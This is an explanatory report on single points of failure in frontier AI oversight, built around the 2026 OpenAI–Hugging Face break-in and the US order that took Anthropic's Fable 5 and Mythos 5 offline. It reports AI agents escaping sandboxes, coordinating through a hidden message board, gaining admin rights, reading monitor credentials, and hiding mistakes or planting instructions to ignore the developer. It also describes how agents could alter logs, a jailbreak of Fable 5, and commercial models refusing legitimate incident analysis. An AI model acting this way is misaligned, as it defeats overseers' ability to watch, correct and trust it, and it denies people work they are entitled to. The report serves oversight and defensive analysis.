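# Single points of failure in the infrastructure used to monitor and control frontier AI

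## What a single point of failure is and who oversees frontier AI

A single point of failure is a part of a system whose failure alone disables a whole function, because no other part performs that function. Engineers use the term mostly for computer networks and power supplies, but it also applies to institutions. A bakery with one oven has a single point of failure, because it cannot make bread when the oven breaks, even if it has plenty of bakers and flour. A second oven solves the problem, but one oven then stands idle much of the time.

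The same problem arises in the oversight of frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI models of their time. In *Loss of Oversight*, a report from the UK's AI Security Institute (a government body that tests such models), Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues divide oversight into three tasks: auditing models for worrying behaviour before release, monitoring them in operation, and investigating incidents afterwards. A fourth task is stopping a model that has become dangerous. Companies and governments do this work with a fairly small set of tools, including activity logs, test reports, cloud accounts, chips, incident registers and shutdown orders. Some of these depend on a single company, office, kind of signal or cryptographic key.

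### Chokepoints

A chokepoint is a place that an activity must pass through, so whoever controls it can watch or stop the activity. If only one road leads into a valley, customs officers at a single post on that road can see every lorry that enters. The lack of another route makes the post useful, but it also makes the post dangerous to depend on. If the officer on duty takes bribes, there is no second post to find the contraband, and if the officer closes the barrier by mistake, the valley gets no deliveries.

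Training a frontier AI model takes enormous numbers of specialised chips. Few companies make these chips, and not many more can rent them out on that scale, so these companies are an obvious chokepoint where a government could monitor who is training what. If a control relies wholly on that chokepoint, the chokepoint is also the control's single point of failure. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), a paper on how to balance power among states, companies, citizens and AI systems, proposes central checks such as independent oversight bodies with subpoena power. It also warns that too much centralisation creates "brittle single points of failure" and a crisis of legitimacy when the central authority errs.

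### Three ways for oversight to go wrong

An oversight mechanism can fail silently. A log stops recording, or alerts go to a mailbox nobody reads, and everything looks normal until someone needs them. The usual result is a missed stop, in which nobody halts an AI system that should have been halted. Idle safeguards are especially prone to silent failure because routine operations don't test them.

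Oversight can also fail through a wrongful stop, in which someone halts an AI system without good reason and the people and firms that rely on it lose the service. A more sensitive alarm, or a second official who can also order a shutdown, makes a missed stop less likely but a wrongful one more likely. Requiring several parties to agree before a shutdown has the opposite effect. Whether a backup helps therefore depends on which error it is meant to prevent.

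The remaining danger is capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the interests of those it oversees, or of whoever controls it, instead of its stated purpose. In the familiar version, officials who depend on companies for information, and perhaps for their next job, begin to see things as the companies do. The government that commands the overseer can also capture it, if ministers use it to punish a disfavoured company or to obtain data it collected for safety. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), which proposes an early-warning system for the frontier AI sector, treats these as separate risks with separate remedies. It recommends cooling-off periods, panels drawn from several groups, and in-house technical expertise to prevent capture by incumbent companies. The remedies for capture by the state are limits on the purpose and amount of data collection, oversight boards, and powers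 that expire unless renewed. Hardly any of these remedies addresses both risks, and moving an overseer out of the industry's reach and into a ministry may only replace one risk with the other.

The AI Security Institute shows how easily a government can redirect an AI oversight body. Rost (2026) notes in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that a ministerial decision created the institute without legislation, and that its mandate shifted twice in fifteen months, away from broad AI safety and towards national security. Bias and discrimination dropped out of its scope. An elected government may well be entitled to set such priorities, so these changes are not in themselves capture, but a government with worse motives could redirect the institute in the same way.

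Capture can also work on individuals. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by staff at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, treats human overseers as a target for attack. It draws on earlier research to list four things an overseer needs: knowledge of the system, power to intervene, control over their own actions, and the right intentions. An overseer needs knowledge to notice a fault and power to do anything about it. Threats take away an overseer's control over their own actions. A hostile recruit lacks the right intentions from the first day, while bad working conditions wear them down more slowly. In the paper's diagram of information flows in a typical arrangement, the oversight staff are the most connected part. They receive complaints from users, operating data from the AI system, instructions from superiors and guidelines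 from an advisory board. An attacker who bribes or threatens them can therefore defeat oversight without compromising anything else.

### Failures with a common cause

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) defines a common-cause failure as the failure of two or more components from a single shared cause. Two ovens that burn gas from the same pipe, for example, both stop working if the pipe fails. In AI oversight, a common-cause failure would disable several seemingly separate safeguards at once. The textbook chapter *Common cause failures* explains that the shared cause creates a single point of failure in a system whose designers added redundancy to avoid one.

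Nuclear plants offer the best-documented examples, because they keep several emergency diesel generators and must report problems with them. The NRC's *Resolution of Generic Issue 145, Actions to Reduce Common-Cause Failures* (1999) mentions staff who drained the fuel tanks of every emergency generator at once to run a chemical test. It also lists contaminated fuel, since one bad delivery can disable every generator. The regulator counted 131 common-cause events among emergency diesel generators from 1980 to 1995, some of them only partial, and 1,346 independent failures. The common-cause events are a small share of the total, but spare generators do not protect against them.

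Two other findings apply to AI. The regulator looks for "coupling factors", features that expose a group of components to the same cause, such as an identical design, a shared maintenance procedure or a common environment. The great majority of common-cause events were discovered outside emergencies. Typically, an inspection found a defect in one component, and staff then found the same defect in its counterpart. Backups can therefore stay broken for a long time before routine testing reveals the fault.

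Dung and Mai (2025) likewise argue in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that layering several techniques for keeping models safe gives no more protection than using one if they all fail under the same conditions.

### How a frontier model reaches its users

Where anyone can watch or stop a model depends on how it is made and delivered. The developer starts with a neural network, a large web of simple computing units, and feeds it billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. Whenever the model makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between the units. These strengths are called weights. A finished model is essentially a file of weights, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, this first stage of training uses tens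 or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Some developers use their own machines and others rent them from a compute provider. The developer then trains the model further to shape its behaviour, adds components such as filters against harmful requests, and installs the system in data centres. Users of a closed model never receive the weights, but send requests through an app, a website or an application programming interface (API, a channel through which other companies' software can use the model). Because every request passes through servers that the developer runs or rents, the developer can log it, refuse it, correct the model for everyone at once, or withdraw the model.

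None of this holds for an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take the files down, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* regards as a real obstacle for casual misusers, but copies on other sites and private disks still work, so the developer cannot reverse the release. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, the developer can no longer see how people use the model or trace misuse to its source, users can remove the safeguards, and fixes help only those who choose to install them. The framework concludes that developers of open models should set stricter limits before release because they can do so little afterwards.

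The same framework lists reduced dependence on any single point of failure among the benefits of open models. Open weights remove a single point of failure in the supply of AI, which also removes a chokepoint for controlling it. For example, a hospital that runs its own copy of a model keeps working through an outage at the developer or a shutdown order to the developer.

However, the largest open models still need a great deal of hardware, so Tse and colleagues expect their misuse to come mainly from well-resourced actors, and those who rent out the hardware keep some control over these users. Also, when many products are built on a few open models, a flaw in one model appears in every product built on it, which is another common-cause failure. An order that switches off a leading closed model leaves open models running, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the best of these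 less than a year behind the leading closed models on prominent benchmarks.

### Who holds which layer

No one designed the oversight of frontier AI as a whole. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control over AI from public information, describes it as spread across partly overlapping instruments, with no single end-to-end control system. Six layers provide most of this oversight.

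| Layer | Who holds it | What the holder can do |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The company that trains the model, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google | Log use, respond to alerts, restrict or withdraw its own closed models |
| Compute provider | Companies that rent out computing power, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google | See which customers rent very large amounts, and cut a customer off |
| Chip maker | Chiefly Nvidia | Build checks or limits into the hardware |
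| Evaluator | Bodies outside the developer, such as the AI Security Institute or the US nonprofit METR | Test models and review safety claims, given access |
| Registry or regulator | Public bodies such as the European Union's AI Office | Collect records of models and incidents; a regulator can also investigate and penalise |
| Shutdown authority | A minister, agency or court, depending on the law | Order a company to halt a system |

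The outer layers of oversight depend on the developer for much of their information, yet outsiders can find out little about who inside these companies has the authority to say no. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored developers' published safety policies, found that most developers had documented no independent oversight of their safety decisions. Only OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver scored above 25% for having a board committee explicitly responsible for AI safety. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* reports that public documents name a role that can approve a model for temporary use before an audit is complete, but no role that would withdraw the model. Both findings concern only what companies disclose. Someone may hold this authority without public documentation, but regulators cannot plan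 around a role they don't know exists.

Some of the six layers form a chain, in which every link is a single point of failure. A shutdown authority has to learn of a problem from a developer's logs or an evaluator's tests, and its order has no effect until the developer or the compute provider carries it out. One company can also control several links, as Google does by developing models, renting out computing power and designing its own chips. Different layers may also rely on the same information. Developers and evaluators both study the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, and both would lose this source of information if the reasoning became unreadable or misleading. Taylor and colleagues interviewed 25 experts, examined five such sources of information, and concluded that the foundations of current oversight are likely to erode unless developers act to preserve them.

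Counting institutions does not show whether oversight has a single point of failure either. Rost rated six arrangements for governing AI partly on their resilience, which includes having more than one body able to do a job. The EU's AI Act was rated "adequate" because it has an AI Office, AI Board, scientific panel, advisory forum and at least 27 national authorities. The AI Security Institute was rated "strained" because nothing would replace it if it lost political support. Developers' voluntary commitments were rated "failing" because no outside mechanism takes over if a company's internal safety arrangements break down. Rost acknowledges that these are one analyst's judgments, and the EU rating looks generous, since most of the EU bodies were not yet working in early 2026 and nobody had tested how they would work together.

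Four questions bring out whether a safeguard depends on too little:

1. What is single here? It may be a company or an office, but also a signal, a key, a budget or one person's consent.
2. What happens if it fails or someone captures it? The answer has to cover wrongful stops as well as missed ones, and how long either would go unnoticed.
3. What else would catch the failure? A backup counts only if it already has the access, the authority and the staff to act.
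4. Does that backup share a cause with the first? If the same company decides whether either of two evaluators may test its model, one refusal removes both.

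## Logs and alerts inside one company: the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

Only the developer of a closed model can see everything the model does, so most oversight starts with the developer's own logs and alerts. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. The models worked as agents, running programs and carrying out long tasks instead of only answering questions. OpenAI had turned off some of their usual safeguards to see their full ability. It kept them in sandboxes, virtual computers that should have had no contact with the outside world, but the agents reached the internet and searched for the answers to the test in the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

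### Who noticed what, and when

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary of the company's technical report, dates the main break-in to the weekend of 11 and 12 July. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, collected credentials and obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face noticed first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, says that an AI-assisted system for sorting security signals had flagged the compromise earlier that week. The company fixed the vulnerability, rebuilt the affected machines and went to the police. It could tell that AI agents had carried out the attack, but not which model they used or who had started them.

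OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, three days after that announcement. It concerned odd use of credentials on an internal OpenAI service and had no obvious link to Hugging Face. Staff investigated, made the connection on 20 July, and told Hugging Face and the public by 21 July. Hugging Face's notice may have helped them, since part of the story was already public. The delay also harmed OpenAI, because between 13 and 19 July the agents turned back to its network and gained full administrator rights over a group of research computers.

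Hugging Face was not especially quick either. It has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests the weekend slowed it down.

OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem before July. Its investigators later found that on 12 May one agent had left a note for others in an internal service that the tests shared. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the service as an improvised message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, a security monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Responders traced it to agents that were using the message board to move through the network, and on-call staff let the test continue. On 4 July the agents overloaded the shared service and it went down. The security team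 opened an incident the next day, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the message board. Testing resumed, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board and were back on the internet.

Axios quotes the technical report as acknowledging that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI's summary, published the same day, says "should have". The stronger wording is fairer because staff had seen agents accessing the internet against the rules more than six weeks before the break-in.

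Other developers have also relied on luck. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) recounts that Anthropic realised its model Mythos had gained access it was not supposed to have when a researcher, at lunch in a park, received an email from the model.

### What there was only one of

Each test ran in its own sandbox, but many sandboxes fetched software from the same internal store, Artifactory. Nuclear regulators would call this store a coupling factor because it exposed all of those tests to the same fault. Agents in supposedly separate tests could pool their discoveries there. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to audit high-risk systems such as those in nuclear plants, told Booth that a sandbox connected to a download service was never truly sealed off. Nuclear plants often physically disconnect high-risk systems from the internet. OpenAI rebuilt the store after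 the outage, but the tests still depended on it, and the isolation failed again almost immediately.

The decision to stop a run also depended on very few people. A team in May and the on-call staff in June each knew part of what was happening. The leaders of the July response did not know about the message board or understand what communication between the agents meant. Each time, one group decided what to do, and OpenAI's summary mentions no second group that reviewed a decision to continue.

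These people also worked for a company with release deadlines to meet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a republished New York Times investigation, reports that two employees had emailed top executives months earlier because they were worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time.

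An OpenAI staff member told Booth that the company carefully monitors agents on its coding platform, but that models under evaluation ran on a separate system without monitoring by default. OpenAI confirms that its monitors for reading a model's written reasoning did not run on these tests. It says the current version of those monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitors for its retrospective review when it already knew what the agents had done. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and the test continued even though the alert on 27 June worked.

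Inside OpenAI, the agents read 956 stored secrets, which according to Axios included credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) identifies this tool as the one that had raised the June alert. Axios does not report that the agents used the credentials. But if an intruder can find a monitor's credentials among a company's other secrets, one break-in may disable both the monitor and the systems it watches.

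Nobody outside OpenAI could check any of this at the time. Hugging Face had the traces on its own machines, but OpenAI held the rest of the record and chose when to share it. Two days after the disclosure, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dodged journalists' questions because the company was still investigating, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the details so that others in the industry could study them. OpenAI published its technical report five weeks after the disclosure. Booth notes that OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose the incident, because the state laws on the subject cover only incidents that risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion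 in damage.

In September the research lab Transluce found data on the open web with new details of what OpenAI's agents had done on US government websites, and it alerted the company. However, Huamani and Burke (2026) report in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* that Transluce could not clearly attribute all the activity it found to OpenAI. Without the developer's logs, outsiders can often tell that an agent did something but not whose agent it was.

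### When commercial models refuse to help

Hugging Face ran into a second dependence during its own investigation. Its analysts wanted an AI model to help them work out what the intruders had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried frontier models behind commercial APIs. The analysis required submitting large numbers of real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The analysts then installed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on Hugging Face's own machines. With its help, they completed work in hours that would usually take days.

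A refusal like this resembles a wrongful stop, since a safeguard denied a service to people with good reason to use it. Other commercial providers are a poor backup if they all block the same kinds of request. It is unclear how many providers Hugging Face tried. Its own account refers to models and providers in the plural, while *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) mentions a single unnamed American model.

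Running the model in-house also kept the attack data, including the stolen credentials, inside the company. Hugging Face did not yet know whose models had attacked it, so if it had sent its evidence to a commercial provider, that provider might have been the company responsible.

OpenAI responded by admitting Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, which OpenAI (2026), in its first statement on the incident, described as letting security teams use its models' capabilities for defence. This helps the firms that OpenAI approves, but OpenAI still decides who may investigate with its models. Hugging Face advises other companies to choose and test a model that they can run themselves before they need it. Delangue has a commercial interest in open models, but the advice is sound because what disabled the commercial models would not affect a local one. Following the advice depends on governments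 continuing to allow such models. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* reported in July that the Trump administration was considering a ban on open-source models. A ban would have some value, because attackers can use an unfiltered model as easily as defenders can, but it would have removed the tool that worked in this incident.

### Why an editable log is weak evidence

Both companies reconstructed the incident from logs, so their accounts are reliable only if the logs are. A program that can edit the log of its own actions can break a rule, then delete the incriminating line or replace it with a harmless one. A log with nothing suspicious in it is therefore very weak evidence that the program followed the rules, because careful tampering can leave the same log as compliance. OpenAI's agents gained administrator rights over part of the company's infrastructure, and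 an agent with such rights may be able to tamper with logs that were supposed to be out of its reach.

Models sometimes hide what they have done. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes models that tried to conceal mistakes and invent missing data during the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the Hugging Face incident. In another case, an unreleased model planted instructions in the summaries it keeps of its own work, including directions to ignore messages from the developer. OpenAI found 27 such summaries. None of the six cases involved an agent rewriting a security log, but a summary that a model writes and later relies on has the same weakness as a log that an agent can edit.

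The usual precaution is to send every log entry immediately to a separate machine, where the monitored system can add entries but not remove them. This prevents the agent from deleting the record of its actions, but whoever controls the separate machine can still alter the log. That person might be an intruder with stolen administrator credentials or a manager who wants to remove an embarrassing entry. A tamper-evident log lets other people detect such changes, although someone with enough access can still make them.

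### How a tamper-evident log works

The basic tool is a hash function, a calculation that turns text of any length into a short string of fixed length called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 64 characters. The same text always gives the same hash, even the smallest change gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash, so a hash can be used to identify a text.

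In a hash chain, the computer calculates each entry's hash from the text of that entry together with the previous hash. Here is a log with four entries, with invented four-character hashes to keep it readable:

| Entry | Text | Input to the hash function | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00 Test 12 starts | Entry 1 | 7c1e |
| 2 | 09:14 Test 12 contacts an outside address | 7c1e + entry 2 | 40ab |
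| 3 | 09:15 Alert goes to on-call engineer | 40ab + entry 3 | d953 |
| 4 | 09:40 Engineer lets test 12 continue | d953 + entry 4 | 1f68 |

Suppose a forger changes entry 2 to "Test 12 contacts an internal address". The hash of 7c1e and the new text is b27d instead of 40ab, so anyone who repeats the calculation sees that the entry and its hash no longer match. If the forger also replaces 40ab with b27d, entry 3 fails the check, because its hash was calculated from 40ab. The forger then has to recalculate every later hash as well, which changes the final hash from 1f68 to e815.

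This forged log is consistent, so a hash chain alone does not protect against someone who can rewrite the whole file. The company also needs to give the latest hash to people outside it. Suppose that at 09:41 it signs 1f68 and sends it to three witnesses, perhaps a regulator, a university and an outside evaluator. If an auditor later recalculates the chain and gets e815, the witnesses' copies expose the forgery, and the company cannot deny having signed 1f68. The witnesses never need to see the log, and they have no practical way to work out its contents from the hash.

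One witness would be another single point of failure, since it could lose its copy or collude with the company. With three, one honest witness who kept the signed hash is enough to expose the change. The witnesses also need to compare hashes, or the company could keep two versions of the log and show different ones to different people.

Hash chains are awkward when an outsider needs to check only one entry. To confirm entry 2 against the final hash, an auditor needs the text of entries 3 and 4 too, and in a real log there could be thousands of later entries, many of them confidential. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, solves this by combining hashes in pairs. With H for the hash function and + for joining two strings, the same four entries give:

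- A = H(entry 1), B = H(entry 2), C = H(entry 3), D = H(entry 4)
- AB = H(A + B), CD = H(C + D)
- Root = H(AB + CD)

The witnesses keep the root. To prove that entry 2 is in the log, the company gives the auditor the text of entry 2 and two hashes, A and CD. The auditor calculates B from the text, AB from A and B, and the root from AB and CD, then compares the result with the witnesses' copy. The auditor never sees the other three entries. Each extra level of the tree adds one hash to the proof but doubles the number of entries the tree can hold, so 15 hashes are enough for a log of 17,000 events.

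The tree also makes it easy to check that a log has only grown. When the log held only the first two entries, its root was AB. A witness who kept AB needs only CD to calculate the new root, and if the result matches the log's current root, the first two entries have not changed. Web browsers already rely on this technique. The organisations that vouch for the identity of websites enter their certificates in public logs with this structure, so anyone can spot a certificate that should not have been issued.

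A tamper-evident log cannot reveal events that nobody recorded. If OpenAI doesn't log a certain kind of activity during a test, the chain will still pass verification without it. Hugging Face describes an attack of tens of thousands of automated actions and a log of more than 17,000 events. One event may well cover several actions, so the figures need not conflict, but no calculation on the log alone could rule out gaps. The method also preserves false entries, and it cannot detect tampering that happens before the next hash is sent to the witnesses. Witnesses can show that someone changed an entry, but they cannot restore the original unless somebody kept a copy.

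Such a log would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face either, because OpenAI's staff had accurate information in May and June and did not stop the tests. It would have helped afterwards, when outsiders had to rely on OpenAI for the record of what its staff knew and when. Hugging Face's log provides an independent check on what happened inside Hugging Face, but not on the warnings inside OpenAI. OpenAI had the security company CrowdStrike validate its understanding of the incident, and METR and Redwood Research separately investigated the models' behaviour. If outsiders had held hashes from May and June, these reviewers could also have confirmed that nobody had altered the log entries since.

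### What OpenAI changed

Some of OpenAI's remedies add a control that can work when another fails. The clearest example is a redesign of its networks. OpenAI says that compromising one test or supporting service should no longer be enough to open a route to the internet or to other internal networks. This addresses the weakness of the shared software store. According to Fried and Sabin, many security experts think such basic measures would have prevented many of the incidents OpenAI has disclosed. But OpenAI still builds all the new barriers itself, so a mistake in how it configures them could affect several at once.

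OpenAI has also improved how it handles alerts. Automated alerts now go to both researchers and security engineers. For the most severe ones, OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June staff traced the alert to real activity by agents, so under this rule they would have been expected to pause the test if OpenAI had classed the alert as one of the most severe. The rule will cause more needless pauses, but pausing an internal test does not interrupt service to customers. OpenAI also promises clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. It would be better if these were different people, but the summary does not specify whether they will be.

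OpenAI now also requires monitors that read a model's reasoning for all training by trial and error and all evaluations in which models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above use tools. This closes the gap that left the July tests unwatched, but it makes many more activities rely on the same kind of signal. The company is also improving how it collects and monitors security logs, but its summary does not mention providing copies or hashes of those logs to anyone outside.

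OpenAI's long-term aim is a system that shuts down severe cases without waiting for a person. There is good reason for this, because much of the damage at Hugging Face took place within 13 hours, according to Constantin, and a human response on a weekend may take longer. But an automatic shutdown puts the decision in one piece of software. Anyone with its credentials might be able to disable it or trigger it, and in July OpenAI's agents read the credentials of a monitoring tool. Such a system would need keys that the monitored network cannot reach, and a second way to stop a run if the software fails.

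The disclosure procedure that OpenAI introduced in September also keeps decisions inside the company. Fried and Sabin report that any employee can flag an incident for review by OpenAI's safety and alignment teams. The company publishes cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days, and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases, generally those involving other organisations, take longer, and an incident like the one at Hugging Face would probably be one of them. Employees who disagree with a decision to withhold a case can appeal to senior leadership, but the New York Times reports that top executives ignored the two employees' emails about monitoring.

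## One government letter: the order that took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026

A month before the break-in at Hugging Face, the US government had stopped two models from OpenAI's rival Anthropic in a single evening. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with safeguards against its use for hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations, which used it to find weaknesses in their own systems. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) and Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) supply most of the timeline, with times in US Eastern Time:

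| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 11 June | Amazon tells the government about a way round Fable 5's safeguards |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to an Anthropic source |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives a letter from the Commerce Department |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Customers worldwide have lost access to both models |
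| 26 June | The department lets approved US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The department lifts the remaining controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic begins restoring Fable 5 to users around the world |

### What the letter required

The Commerce Department acted under export control law, which restricts the goods, software and technical information that US companies may send abroad. Its Bureau of Industry and Security usually sets these restrictions through public rules. The bureau can act more quickly with an "is-informed" letter, in which it privately tells one company that it needs a licence for certain transactions. The requirement takes effect at once. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has regularly used such letters to restrict sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to particular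 buyers in China.

The letter to Anthropic went much further. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence before Anthropic gave either model to any "foreign person" anywhere, until further notice, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. Foreign persons include companies incorporated abroad and anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. The requirement also covers foreign persons inside the United States, because export law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner there as an export to that person's home country. On the department's reading, Anthropic would be exporting Fable 5 to Canada if a Canadian engineer on a temporary visa opened it in a Seattle office, even if the engineer worked for Anthropic.

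The order did not bar Americans from using either model, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Many people also use a model indirectly, through software their employer has connected to it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that the order covers a company's foreign staff and contractors even if they use the model only through such software. With hours to comply and under threat of prosecution, Anthropic switched off both models for everyone.

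The servers behind a closed model are a chokepoint, and the June order suggests that export controls can work there. This conflicts with R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*, which argues that export controls can only work where there are physical chokepoints. Anthropic had no way to tell users apart at the servers, so it could only cut off access for everyone.

### Two accounts of the reasons

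Lutnick gave no reasons in the letter, so the government's case comes from officials' later remarks, many of them anonymous. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon researchers testing Fable 5 found a jailbreak (a way to bypass a model's safeguards) and told Anthropic. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. A White House official quoted in *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) said that the government checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency (NSA) and felt it had "proof". Officials urged Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for more time and information but made no commitment. In the administration's view,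 Anthropic had spent months warning that models of this class were too dangerous for general release, then showed little concern when a trusted partner got past the safeguards.

There may have been a second reason for the order. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reports a suspicion that a group linked to China had used Mythos. Anthropic says officials did not raise this when discussing the jailbreak and the controls. However, Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the administration had threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier over Mythos access for a foreign company it linked to the Chinese Communist Party. A source close to Anthropic said the company was a global telecoms firm and Anthropic had already cut it off. Herrera and Nolan also cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pressing for emergency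 controls before Fable 5 came out. If so, Amazon's report may have triggered the order without being the main reason for it.

Anthropic replied that the finding was narrow. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a demonstration that exposed a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. Anthropic later found in tests that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic doubts that any developer can yet prevent every jailbreak, and argued that recalling models over narrow ones would stop almost all new releases.

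Anthropic ran these comparisons itself and had a strong incentive to play the finding down. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with Amazon's report, though Anthropic had shown her the report. Still, Anthropic named the models it compared, while officials described the danger only in general terms.

The two sides also disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on 12 June asking the company to pull the model. The Anthropic source described a 1 p.m. call that included a deadline but no details of the threat. Anthropic says the government had explicitly approved Fable 5's release, but a source close to the company told Axios only that officials knew of the plan and did not object.

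### Why it was so quick

Anthropic took both models offline less than five hours after the letter arrived, and about a day after Jassy spoke to Bessent. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a congressional committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and did not need to. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy would have had a say in an ordinary export licence application. Officials from the White House, the Treasury and the NSA took part in discussions before the order, but only Lutnick had to sign it.

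When asked who had analysed the risk, Kessler named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's model-testing body, which is also part of the Commerce Department. He insisted that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". But the only specific evidence publicly reported came from Amazon. Axios mentions calls from at least five other companies but doesn't make clear whether they had found anything themselves. If they were repeating Amazon's finding, their calls added no independent evidence.

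The government did not publish the letter, which removed another possible check on the order. Outsiders could not read the letter until Bloomberg published it on 16 June. Even then, other developers could not tell what standard Fable 5 had failed to meet or whether their own models met it. The public learned of the order on the first night because Anthropic announced it. A developer less willing to quarrel with the government might have told customers only that the models were unavailable.

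Customers could also get Fable 5 through Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud services, but Anthropic still controlled the model. Legion, a US company that makes software for lawyers and employs Canadian developers, called the harm to its business "existential" in a lawsuit described in The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Customers could still use Anthropic's older models as a weaker substitute.

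The same office also controlled whether access would be restored. On 18 June, in the letter *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick what criteria he would use to restore access, who would decide, and whether he had held other publicly available models to the same standard. Eight days later he allowed more than 100 US institutions to use Mythos 5 again, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The exemption covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) adds that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time and left Fable 5 under the original restrictions.

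When Lutnick lifted those controls too, he cited three commitments from Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). He may reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks its commitments or circumstances change. Anthropic also offered government testers early access to its most advanced models and computing power for their research. It trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but interrupts harmless programming work more often.

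### Success, wrongful stop or capture

People who want governments to be able to halt a dangerous model have some reason to be pleased. Officials heard about a possible flaw in the safeguards of a very capable hacking tool, and the tool was offline the next day. They could not be sure in the first hours that the flaw was minor, and a shutdown could be reversed later, unlike a serious cyberattack. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

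However, the order was poorly suited to containing the jailbreak, which works for American criminals as well as foreign ones. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, it could have complied fully while leaving Fable 5, with the flaw unfixed, available to everyone in the United States with the required legal status. The order contained the jailbreak only because Anthropic could not restrict access that selectively. The order better fits the concern about China, but the reported cases of suspected Chinese access involved Mythos, not the public model.

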